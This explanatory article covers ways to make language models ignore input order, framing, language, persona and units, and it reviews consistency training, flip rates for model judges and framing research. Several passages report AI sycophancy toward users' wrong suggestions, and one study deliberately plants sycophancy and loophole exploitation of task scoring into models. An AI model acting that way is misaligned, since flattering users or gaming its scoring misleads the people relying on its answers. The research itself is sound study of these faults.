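# Making AI systems ignore features that every input must have: ordering, framing, language, persona and units

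## Features that cannot be removed from an input

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text in reply. Some features of the input should not affect the reply but often do. A model may choose a different option when the options are reordered, or give different advice when the same question is asked in another language. The usual way to find and fix such a fault is to compare the model's replies with and without the feature, which works only if the feature can be removed.

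A common way to grade the output of other models is to give a model a question with two candidate answers and have it pick the better one. If the model tends to favor the answer that comes first, we can't remove the order to see what it would have picked otherwise, because any text that contains both answers must put one before the other. Showing the model one answer at a time and comparing the scores would avoid this problem, but it would change the task, because the model would no longer compare the answers directly.

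Suppose a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. This sentence can also sway a model, and the tendency to go along with a user's stated views is known as sycophancy. But a developer can delete the sentence and use the model's answer to the shorter prompt as a reference. Developers can't get a reference this way for order, wording, language or unit of measurement, because every question has some wording in some language, and every length is given in some unit.

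### Forms and orbits

An input with two candidate answers, P and Q, has two *forms*, one with P first and one with Q first. A form is one of the equivalent ways of presenting the same input, and the set of all its forms is the *orbit* of the input. With four candidate answers, the orbit has 24 forms.

The changes that turn one form into another make up a mathematical group. Doing nothing counts as a change, every change has another that undoes it, and two changes in a row amount to a single change that is also in the set. (A group must also satisfy associativity, which changes carried out one after another always do.) For two answers, the group has two members, keeping the order and swapping it, and swapping twice restores the original. If $G$ is the group and $x$ the input, the orbit is $G \cdot x = \{g \cdot x : g \in G\}$. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) defines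 the orbit of a prompt this way, with examples that include reordered answer options, renumbered points in a graph and renamed variables in a program.

*Invariance* means that the model gives the same answer to every form of an input. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, where $f$ is the model and $g$ is a change of form. *Equivariance* means that the answer changes in step with the form, so that $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where $g'$ is the matching change to the output. Which one a developer should ask for depends on how the model states its choice. A model that quotes the better answer should be invariant, quoting the same text in both orders. A model that replies "first" or "second" should be equivariant, switching its reply when the answers switch places. If it replies "first" both times, its output looks stable, but it has picked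 P once and Q once. A developer can easily turn equivariance into invariance, as Tahmasebi and Weber do, by undoing the change to the output. In the example, that means replacing "first" with the name of the answer that was in that position.

Invariance only requires that a model's answer stay the same when the form of the input changes. An invariant model can still prefer P to Q by a wide margin, and it can pick the worse answer in both orders.

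A *neutral form* is a version of the input without the feature, so the model's answer to it can serve as the reference. The question with "I think the answer is B" has a neutral form because that sentence can be deleted, but the comparison of P and Q doesn't, because one of them has to come first. A *standard form* (or canonical form) is a member of the orbit chosen by convention to represent the rest, such as the one that lists the answers alphabetically. It is not neutral, because it still has an order.

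### Training against a clean prompt

Where a neutral form exists, the remedy is fairly simple and is called consistency training. Researchers call the neutral form the *clean prompt* and the version with the biasing cue the *wrapped prompt*. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that works on the model's output. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) records the model's own reply $y$ to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give that reply to the wrapped prompt by minimising $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the reply. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, because the training target is the model's own reply.

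Chua and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, using cues in which the user suggests an answer. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. On question types not included in the training, this difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3. A control model given the same amount of training without cues still had a difference of 16 points.

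Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that works inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Activation Consistency Training (ACT) pushes the activations on the wrapped prompt towards those that the original model had on the clean prompt. Its loss is the average of

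$$\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\text{init},t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert^2$$

over layers $l$ and token positions $t$, where $h$ stands for the activations and "init" marks the model before training. Only the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share enters the average, because training on all positions proved unstable. Irpan and colleagues had first checked that the idea could work at all by copying the clean prompt's activations directly into the model while it read the wrapped one. With this transplant the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, against 49% without it.

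To test the two training methods, they built wrapped prompts in which the user favours a wrong option and trained five Google models on them. They then tested the models on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with wrong suggestions inserted. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided sycophancy.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
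| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

The four Gemma models gained roughly 10 to 15 points from either method. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the least room to improve, gained about three points with BCT, and its change under ACT is within the margin of error. BCT had little effect on general ability, with accuracy on the unmodified exam rising or falling by less than two points for every model. ACT lowered that accuracy by about two and a half points for both the smallest and the largest model.

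Later variants of BCT do better. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on replies it generates during training, whereas BCT records its targets once in advance. Across three model families, the new method cut the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the version with fixed targets.

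In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small open models with four such methods, including BCT and ACT. Suggestions of the correct answer lost about as much influence as suggestions of a wrong one, so the models had not learned to ignore only bad advice. Every training cue came before the question. When the cue was moved to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. The cue's position therefore mattered a good deal, and position is a feature that cannot be removed without deleting the cue itself.

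### The two assumptions

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that these methods assume that a clean prompt exists and that the model behaves well on it.

Developers can at least check that a model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so in their experiments on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests) they kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request. Starting from a faulty model is riskier. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained faults into open models and then applied seven consistency methods, again including BCT and ACT. Every method made planted sycophancy worse more often than it reduced it; only 12% to 42% of training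 runs reduced it, depending on the method. The same training generally reduced another planted fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. The outcome therefore depends on the fault, and a model's consistency is not evidence that its answers are right.

No amount of checking helps if there is no clean prompt. Chua and colleagues tested this case by using the comparison of two answers described above as one of their held-out biases. They asked the model which of two replies was better, swapped the order, and counted how often its choice changed. The choice changed in 51% of cases before training, 49% after BCT on user suggestions, and 48% with the control model. BCT beat the control on all eight other biases in the study, seven of which were not used in training. Chua and colleagues suggest that order may be harder because the prompt contains no explicit biasing text for the model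 to learn to ignore. They did not train on reordered answers, so this is a failure of transfer, and it leaves open whether training aimed at order would work.

BCT as it stands is poorly suited to that training. Suppose a developer chooses the form with P first as the reference. A model that always picks the first answer replies P, and BCT then trains it to reply P when Q comes first as well. The trained model is invariant to order, but its preference for P comes only from its original position bias and the developer's choice of reference. If the form with Q first had been the reference, the same procedure would have trained the model to prefer Q.

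Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, note that a prompt may have no clean version because the feature is spread through the whole text. For example, spelling and turns of phrase can reveal who is writing, with no particular words to delete. The paper's method can work without a clean prompt. It is one of several self-agreement training methods, which reward a model for answering different forms of a prompt alike without treating any one form as the reference.

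### Exact and approximate equivalents

All of this assumes that the forms are equivalent, which is certain for some features and a judgement for others. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (Villar, Hogg and colleagues, 2023) brought into machine learning a distinction from physics that helps to separate the two kinds. A *passive* symmetry comes from an arbitrary choice in how someone represents the data, so it holds exactly and needs no experiment. An *active* symmetry concerns a change to the thing itself, and only observation can establish it. The paper's example is a protein, a long molecule that folds into a shape. How it folds cannot depend on the coordinate system a scientist uses to describe it, which is a passive symmetry. Whether it folds the same way after someone physically turns it is an empirical question, because gravity might have an effect.

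Reorderings and changes of unit are passive symmetries. If P and Q are in no particular order, "P, Q" and "Q, P" describe the same comparison. Similarly, five kilometres and 5,000 metres are the same distance. Dividing by 1,000 undoes multiplying by 1,000, so changes of unit form a group, just as reorderings do.

A rewriting is exact only if everything that depends on the choice changes together. A developer who shuffles the options of an exam question but leaves "both of the above" untouched has written a different question. Converting the distances in a physics problem but leaving the speeds in the old unit also changes the problem, and if a converted figure is rounded, converting it back no longer returns the original. Tahmasebi and Weber note that most rewritings of interest are exact when applied to the structured object behind the prompt, such as the list of options, which is then written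 out in a fixed way. The original order must also be arbitrary. Shuffling search results sorted by relevance destroys the information in their order.

Translation redescribes the same request, as a passive symmetry does, but it is not reversible. A translator who puts the English "you" into German has to choose between the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie", and translating back erases the choice. Translation fits another class that Villar and colleagues mention, called observer symmetries. Two photographs of one object from slightly different angles show the same thing for most purposes, but no reversible operation turns one into the other, so there is no group. For language, then, the orbit is only a collection of translations that somebody has accepted as good enough. When a model answers two of them differently, the translation may be the cause.

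Framing, the choice among different descriptions of the same facts, is a mixed case. "90% of patients survive" can be converted into "10% of patients die" and back by arithmetic, but a listener may not learn the same thing from both, because a speaker's choice of description can itself convey information. Most reframings in practice are much less exact than this one.

Changing the identity of the person a request concerns is an active change, whereas changing a unit changes only the description. This is true even when the change is reversible. Demir and colleagues, for example, swap words such as "she" and "he" by fixed rules, and applying the swap twice restores the text. Whether the answer should stay the same depends on the request, as it does when a developer gives the model another persona to speak in. Demir and colleagues use 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender.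 Under their labels, 1,737 pairs call for the same response, such as requests for cooking instructions, and 379 call for different responses, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach is acceptable for the remaining 466, which include requests for advice before a blind date. Demir and colleagues developed the labelling policy with domain experts, but they still describe the labels as resting on contestable normative claims.

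## How invariance is measured when no form is the reference

When a prompt has a clean version, a tester can take the model's answer to that version as the baseline and count how often its answers to altered versions differ. For example, *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measures the share of a model's decisions about whether a passage is biased that change when the passage contains noise that leaves its meaning intact.

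The comparison of P and Q has no such baseline. If a judge (a model that grades other models' output) picks P in one order and Q in the other, there is no reason to treat one verdict rather than the other as its real preference, so a tester can only compare the forms with one another. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that this comparison still reveals errors. Swapping two answers can't change which one is better, so a verdict that changes with the order is wrong in at least one order, whatever the true ranking is.

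### Flip rate and variance over the orbit

The *flip rate* is the share of inputs on which the model's choice changes when the form changes. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, define it for pairs of answers as

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[c^{(i)}_{PQ} \neq c^{(i)}_{QP}\right]$$

where $c_{PQ}$ is the answer the judge picks when P comes first, $c_{QP}$ is the one it picks when Q comes first, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Both symbols stand for answers, not positions. A judge that always replies "first" therefore has a flip rate of 100%, and one that tosses a coin has a flip rate of about 50%.

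When an input has more than two forms, invariance can be measured in several ways. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) counts a multiple-choice question as flipped if even one tested order produces a different answer. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports the share of the 24 orders that agree with the most common answer. If a model picks the same option in 23 of 24 orders, the question is flipped by the first measure and 96% consistent by the second. Adding orders can raise the flip rate but never lower it, so two flip rates are comparable only if they use the same number of orders.

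Running all 24 orders takes a lot of compute. Goliakova and colleagues did it for ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 17 tasks, to see whether fewer orders would be enough. The flip rate from as many orders as there are options predicted the full rate well across models and tasks ($R^2$ above 0.9), while two random orders were much less reliable. This supports using the smaller set to compare models, but it is little evidence of which particular questions flip, and a set of rotations can miss some effects of order.

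A flip rate ignores how strongly the model leaned each way. The *variance over the orbit* takes this into account. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) defines it as

$$V = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_g\,\lVert p_{i,g} - \bar{p}_i \rVert^2$$

where $p_{i,g}$ lists the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers on form $g$ of input $i$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is their average over the forms. Suppose one judge gives P a probability of 90% in one order and 60% in the other. Its choice doesn't flip, and its variance is 0.045. A second judge gives P 55% and 45%. It flips, but its variance is only 0.005. The order moved the first judge much further, and the flip rate alone would suggest the opposite.

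### Agreement and correctness

Neither measure uses the right answer, so neither can show whether a model's consistent answers are right. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) distinguishes *orbit invariance*, where the model gives the same answer to every form, from *orbit correctness*, where it answers every form correctly. Only orbit correctness requires the tester to know the right answer. The share of questions with orbit correctness is also the *worst-form accuracy*, because a question counts only if the model answers even its worst form correctly.

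In the example below, a model answers four questions in two orders, and P is the right answer each time.

| Question | Choice with P first | Choice with Q first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | Right in both orders |
| 2 | P | Q | Picks the first answer both times |
| 3 | Q | P | Picks the second answer both times |
| 4 | Q | Q | Consistent but wrong |

The model's accuracy is 50% with P first and 50% with Q first, so accuracy alone shows no effect of order. But the model's choice changes with the order on questions 2 and 3, so the flip rate is 50%. Orbit invariance is also 50%, because the choice stays the same on questions 1 and 4. Worst-form accuracy is 25%, because the model answers only question 1 correctly in both orders.

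*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) relates average accuracy to invariance for questions posed in two forms. Let $R$ be the share of questions that the model gets right in both forms, $D$ the share it gets wrong in both, and $U$ the share it gets right in exactly one. Average accuracy is $R + U/2$, and invariance is $R + D$. A model with an average accuracy of 50% could be right in both forms on half of the questions and wrong in both on the rest, or it could be right in exactly one form on every question.

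Cases like Question 4, where the answers are consistent but wrong, are the reason for reporting correctness beside invariance. They are more common on harder tests. They made up at most 0.3% of Atta-Duncan's arithmetic problems, which the models nearly always solved in their plain form. Shaik and colleagues used JudgeBench, a harder test that supplies a reference verdict for each pair of responses. Among the pairs on which their four judges did not flip, 31% to 40% of verdicts disagreed with the reference.

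A model can also give matching answers by chance. One that replies "yes" to 90% of questions at random will give matching replies to two forms 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* therefore also reports invariance corrected for chance agreement. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) argues that a tester can measure agreement and correctness separately only when the forms are guaranteed to be equivalent and there is an exact answer key. Reordered exam questions usually meet both conditions. Translations are not guaranteed to be equivalent, and comparisons of two essays often have no exact answer key.

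### Separating the effect of order from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt hasn't changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. But the order of the responses was random on each run, so this figure combines the effects of order and chance, which can't be separated afterwards.

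The remedy is to repeat the same order as well as swapping it. Suppose a judge picks P with probability $a$ when P comes first and $b$ when Q comes first. Two independent runs in the same order disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$ or $2b(1-b)$. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$. If we subtract the average of the first two from the third, we get

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2a(1-a) + 2b(1-b)\right] = (a-b)^2$$

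The result is zero whenever order has no effect, however noisy the judge is. It equals twice the variance over the orbit for that pair. Squaring makes moderate effects look small. If changing the order shifts the probability of picking P from 30% to 70%, this adds only 16 points to the flip rate.

For some judges, the correction for verdicts that change on repetition is negligible. Shaik and colleagues tested four small open models, set to always output their most probable next word, on 100 pairs. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 comparisons of statements and got a different result 1.4% of the time, compared with flip rates from swapping of 8.8% and 8.5% in two studies.

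The change from repeating the same prompt matters a good deal for judges that reason before answering. Zarei and colleagues asked four judges to compare summaries of science articles from *The Guardian*, and ran the same prompts three times on 50 of the articles. The table gives percentages and includes the range of the flip rate over the three runs. The last column is the flip rate minus the change from repeating the same prompt.

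| Judge | Verdicts changed on repeating | Flip rate on swapping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6 | 45.3–46.7 | 44–45 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8 | 42.3–46.3 | 30–34 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9 | 20.7–26.0 | 6–11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1 | 31.0–32.7 | 27–29 |

Chance alone would produce more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's flips. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness) to zero doesn't solve this, because GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting and GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning still varies at zero.

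### How large order effects are now

The full study by Zarei and colleagues, from November 2026, covered 200 articles. Four models summarised each article to about a tenth of its length, giving six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 pairs overall. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to name a winner. Flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Flip rates also depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. GPT-5-mini flipped on 27% of pairs when the article came before the summaries and 49% when it came after. With the same change, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 53% to 33%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after. So a preference for the first answer may depend as much on the prompt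 as on the model.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen judges on SAGE, a benchmark of 650 questions with six candidate answers each. The easy version uses answers from six models of very different ability, and the hard version uses six answers from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones when the two answers swapped places. GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%. These figures are upper limits on the effect of order, because each order ran only once, with ordinary randomness, and a verdict of "equal" in only one order also counted as a conflict. The near-identical scores over ten repetitions don't rule out noise, because an average over thousands of noisy verdicts is also stable. Human graders conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of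 hard ones, but different people saw the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

BayesJudge, a statistical model by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), estimates which position each judge favors, which a flip rate doesn't show. Let $\theta$ be the judge's preference for P over Q and $\beta$ its bias toward the first position. The log-odds of picking P over Q are then $2\theta + 2\beta$ when P comes first and $2\theta - 2\beta$ when Q does. Adding the two cancels the position bias, and subtracting them isolates it. A tester who uses only one order can't separate the preference from the bias.

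On pairs of news summaries, $\beta$ was about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Negative values favor the second position, though −0.11 is compatible with no bias. For a pair that the judge otherwise rates equally, −0.57 means odds of about 3 to 1 for the second summary, and −2.35 means odds of about 110 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one pair.

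A single $\beta$ per judge is probably too simple, because Zarei and colleagues found that the layout changed the direction of the bias. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first response. *JEV versus LLMs* reports that one model leaned clearly towards the second statement in one study and hardly at all in the other, with nearly the same flip rate in both.

Exam questions and document searches show smaller effects. The broadest survey, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026), put the right option of every question in the MMLU exam at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but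 left it unchanged for GPT-5.2. Size and reasoning did not help everywhere, since GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

Li and colleagues also placed the document that answers a question among 19 irrelevant ones. Moving it changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any of four languages, and Qwen3-1.7B's by up to 9.8 points. With 500 questions per language, gaps of two or three points may be partly chance. They conclude that models with an extended thinking mode are nearly immune to position bias. The results are good evidence about accuracy, but the gap is an aggregate and can miss changes in individual answers. In the four-question example, it would be zero despite a flip rate of 50%.

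### When the judge may answer "equal"

All of Zarei and colleagues' flip rates above come from forced choices. If a judge may also answer "equal", it can pick the same answer in both orders, pick the same position in both orders, answer "equal" in both, or answer "equal" in only one. The last outcome is also a disagreement, but a count of reversed preferences leaves it out.

Whether allowing "equal" helps depends on whether the tester counts pairs that the judge calls "equal" in only one order as disagreements. When Zarei and colleagues allowed it with the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs. But it answered "equal" in only one order on another 26.4%, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%. Reversals fell in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, and total disagreement rose in six. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on only one pair with the article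 first, yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%, because mentioning a tie in the prompt changed its other verdicts.

Results were better when the judge scored four separate criteria, such as fluency and factual consistency, and first wrote an analysis of each summary. Adding that analysis and the "equal" option together cut total disagreement by 44% to 65%. But most of the new agreement consisted of ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues recommend reporting the share of consistent winners alongside the disagreement rate, because a judge that always answers "equal" is perfectly invariant but useless.

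Forced choices have the opposite defect of hiding ties altogether. Zhang and colleagues prove that such data are consistent with any share of ties. If a judge picks P 60% of the time, it may have a real preference in every comparison, or it may find half of the comparisons equal, prefer P in 30% and prefer the alternative in 20%.

When a judge changes its choice because the answers were swapped, it does less harm if the answers are nearly equal. If P and Q are equally good, neither choice is wrong, and the fault is reporting a preference when neither answer is better. This can still do damage if one competitor's answer always comes first, because many small biases then add up in its favor. If P is clearly better, the judge chose the worse answer in one of the two orders.

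Near-ties should also flip more often. In BayesJudge's equations, swapping the order changes the more likely choice exactly when the preference is weaker than the position bias ($|\theta| < |\beta|$). A flip rate therefore depends on how many close pairs the test contains as well as on the judge, which would explain why every judge did worse on the hard version of SAGE. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), chance variation in an unchanged judge's verdicts was also greatest on near-ties, so the noise baseline should come from pairs as close as those in the swap test.

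The evidence from individual pairs is more mixed. Zarei and colleagues found that pairs on which a judge flipped were barely more similar in content than the others (similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868). But all of their pairs were similar in content, and similar texts can still differ in quality. The difference was larger between pairs that judges called "equal" in both orders (0.893) and pairs for which they named a winner in both orders (0.865).

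Near-ties can't explain all flips. Each pair in JudgeBench has a better and a worse response according to the reference, yet the judges that Shaik and colleagues tested still flipped on 32% to 50% of them. On those pairs, the verdict from the original order matched the reference 47% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

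## Framing, and when a difference in description is information

A judge whose verdict depends on the order of two answers has clearly made a mistake, but a choice that depends on framing is harder to call a mistake. Many psychologists treat it as a plain error too. Others argue that the description is often evidence about the facts, so a sensible listener should respond to it. If they are right, training a model to ignore framing could remove sensible responses along with the faulty ones.

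### The disease problem

The best-known example is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read descriptions of the programs in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

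| Description | Certain program | Gamble | Share choosing the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, so both groups apparently faced the same choice. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so neither program is better by that measure. Yet most people chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

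Psychologists call this risky-choice framing. Attribute framing is simpler because it involves a single item and a single proportion. People rate a medical treatment more highly when told that 85% of patients survive than when told that 15% die, and they prefer beef labeled "75% lean" to beef labeled "25% fat".

Both effects conflict with *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman considered this principle indispensable to any theory of how people ought to choose. They concluded in 1986 that no single theory could both describe choice accurately and prescribe how to choose well, because people break the principle so often. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) reports that most psychologists of reasoning still agree with them, but he disputes the principle.

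The argument for description invariance has three premises:

- The two descriptions pick out the same outcomes.
- A choice should depend only on the outcomes.
- The speaker's choice of description tells the listener nothing else that bears on the choice.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

Mandel (2015) argues in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* that the two descriptions don't refer to the same outcomes. They are equivalent only if "200" means exactly 200, and people often use a number as a minimum. Someone who says "I have $20 for the taxi" isn't lying if they have $25. Saving at least 200 of 600 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so a person who reads the numbers this way has good reason to choose differently between the two descriptions.

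Mandel tested this with a version of the problem about 600 people in a war zone. After choosing, participants reported how they had understood the number in the certain program: 64% said "at least", 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read the number as a minimum. When Mandel described the certain program in full, as saving 200 people and not saving the other 400, the share who read the number as a minimum fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

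A more direct test is to add the word "exactly" to the original sentences. When Mandel did this, 59% chose the certain program in the version about lives saved and 43% in the version about deaths, compared with 58% and 26% under the original wording. But each group had only about 38 people, so the smaller gap could have been due to chance. In the blog post *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the extra word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" with students for years. In two years' classes combined, 63% chose the certain program in the version about lives saved and 25% in the version about deaths.

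Reading the numbers as minimums therefore probably explains some people's choices but not the whole effect. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that bets with sums of money produce similar effects, though this reading is implausible there. The full description removes the effect, but it removes both the ambiguity and the one-sided emphasis, so we can't tell which of them was responsible.

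### Reasons that a description brings into view

Bermúdez rejects the premise that a choice should depend only on the outcomes. He argues that people always choose between outcomes as they see them under some description, and that a description can draw attention to a genuine reason. In Aeschylus's play, for example, the Greek commander Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail. He prefers obeying Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, yet he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and considers them rational when a situation is too complex for one description to capture adequately.

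Self-control is a more everyday case. Bermúdez cites a 1975 experiment in which children could have a small treat at once or a larger one if they waited. Children told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs" waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think about how the treats tasted waited 5. A person who wants to resist temptation can use this effect deliberately.

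In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau replies that preferences like Agamemnon's hold only when all else is equal. In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) also object that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon welcomes one aspect of the sacrifice and dreads another, but he still has to judge the sacrifice as a whole, and its merits don't depend on what he calls it. This reply seems right, at least for someone giving advice. A good adviser would raise both aspects whichever one Agamemnon mentioned, and give much the same advice either way.

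Bermúdez does not defend the usual choices in the disease problem. People facing that problem generally fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent, whereas Agamemnon knows all along that his are.

In a different defense, McKenzie and colleagues argue that two conflicting choices prove one of them was wrong only if one option really was better, and people's preferences are often too incomplete for that. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 with no exact price in mind. If they buy it for $15 one day and refuse it at that price the next, neither decision is an error. Values can also conflict, as they did for the student in Sartre's example who was torn between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother.

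This is a better defense of the individual choices than of the overall pattern. If people without a settled preference picked at random, the wording would make no difference on average. In the disease problem, the wording changed the share choosing the certain program by 50 percentage points, so whoever writes the description has a good deal of control over the decision. The same is true of a model that advises millions of people, even if no single piece of advice is clearly wrong.

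### What the speaker's choice of words gives away

The remaining premise is that the speaker's choice of description carries no relevant information. Sher and McKenzie (2006) show how this can fail by distinguishing two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is, and *information equivalent* if a listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent, but a doctor may be more inclined to mention survival when a treatment works better than usual, so a listener may be able to infer something about the treatment from the doctor's choice. Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage* in *Framing effects and rationality*.

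The argument is a simple application of probability. Let $C$ be the fact that the treatment is better than usual, and let $s$ and $d$ stand for the doctor describing it in terms of survival or death. If

$$P(s \mid C) > P(s \mid \text{not } C)$$

then it follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, that

$$P(C \mid s) > P(C \mid d)$$

Suppose half of all treatments are better than usual, and doctors mention survival for 70% of those and 40% of the others, and otherwise mention deaths. A patient who hears about survival should put the chance that the treatment is better than usual at $0.35/(0.35 + 0.20)$, or 64%. A patient who hears about deaths should put it at $0.15/(0.15 + 0.30)$, or 33%. Patients are therefore rational to rate the treatment more highly when they hear about survival.

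Speakers do choose their words in this way. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die with five sides of one color and one side of another, then describe the result of six rolls. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if black was the rare color, compared with 36% if it was the common one. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. Listeners pick up on this without trying to. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full glass into an empty one. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when the experimenter asked for a "half-empty" glass than when the experimenter asked for a "half-full" one.

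Speakers also reveal their opinions by how they frame a description. Sher and McKenzie had people read about either an excellent or a terrible research team, with the same numbers of successful and failed projects in both descriptions. Those who read about the excellent team were much more likely to report its successes than its failures. In an earlier study by other researchers, managers gave a team more money when its record was described in terms of successes.

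These experiments are good evidence that attribute framing is often reasonable. They show that people's ratings shift in the right direction, but not that the shift is the right size. The evidence on the disease problem is weaker. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe the two programs for a committee, 81% of those who preferred the certain program described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But nearly everyone described the gamble in terms of both lives and deaths, whereas the original problem uses the same frame for both programs. McKenzie and colleagues still regard the role of information leakage in such problems as unproven.

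Leakage also depends on the speaker's motives. When Leong (2018) had speakers and listeners compete instead of cooperate, speakers no longer chose frames according to what was higher than expected, and listeners no longer drew conclusions from the frames. So wording that is evidence when a doctor uses it can be worth ignoring when an advertiser does.

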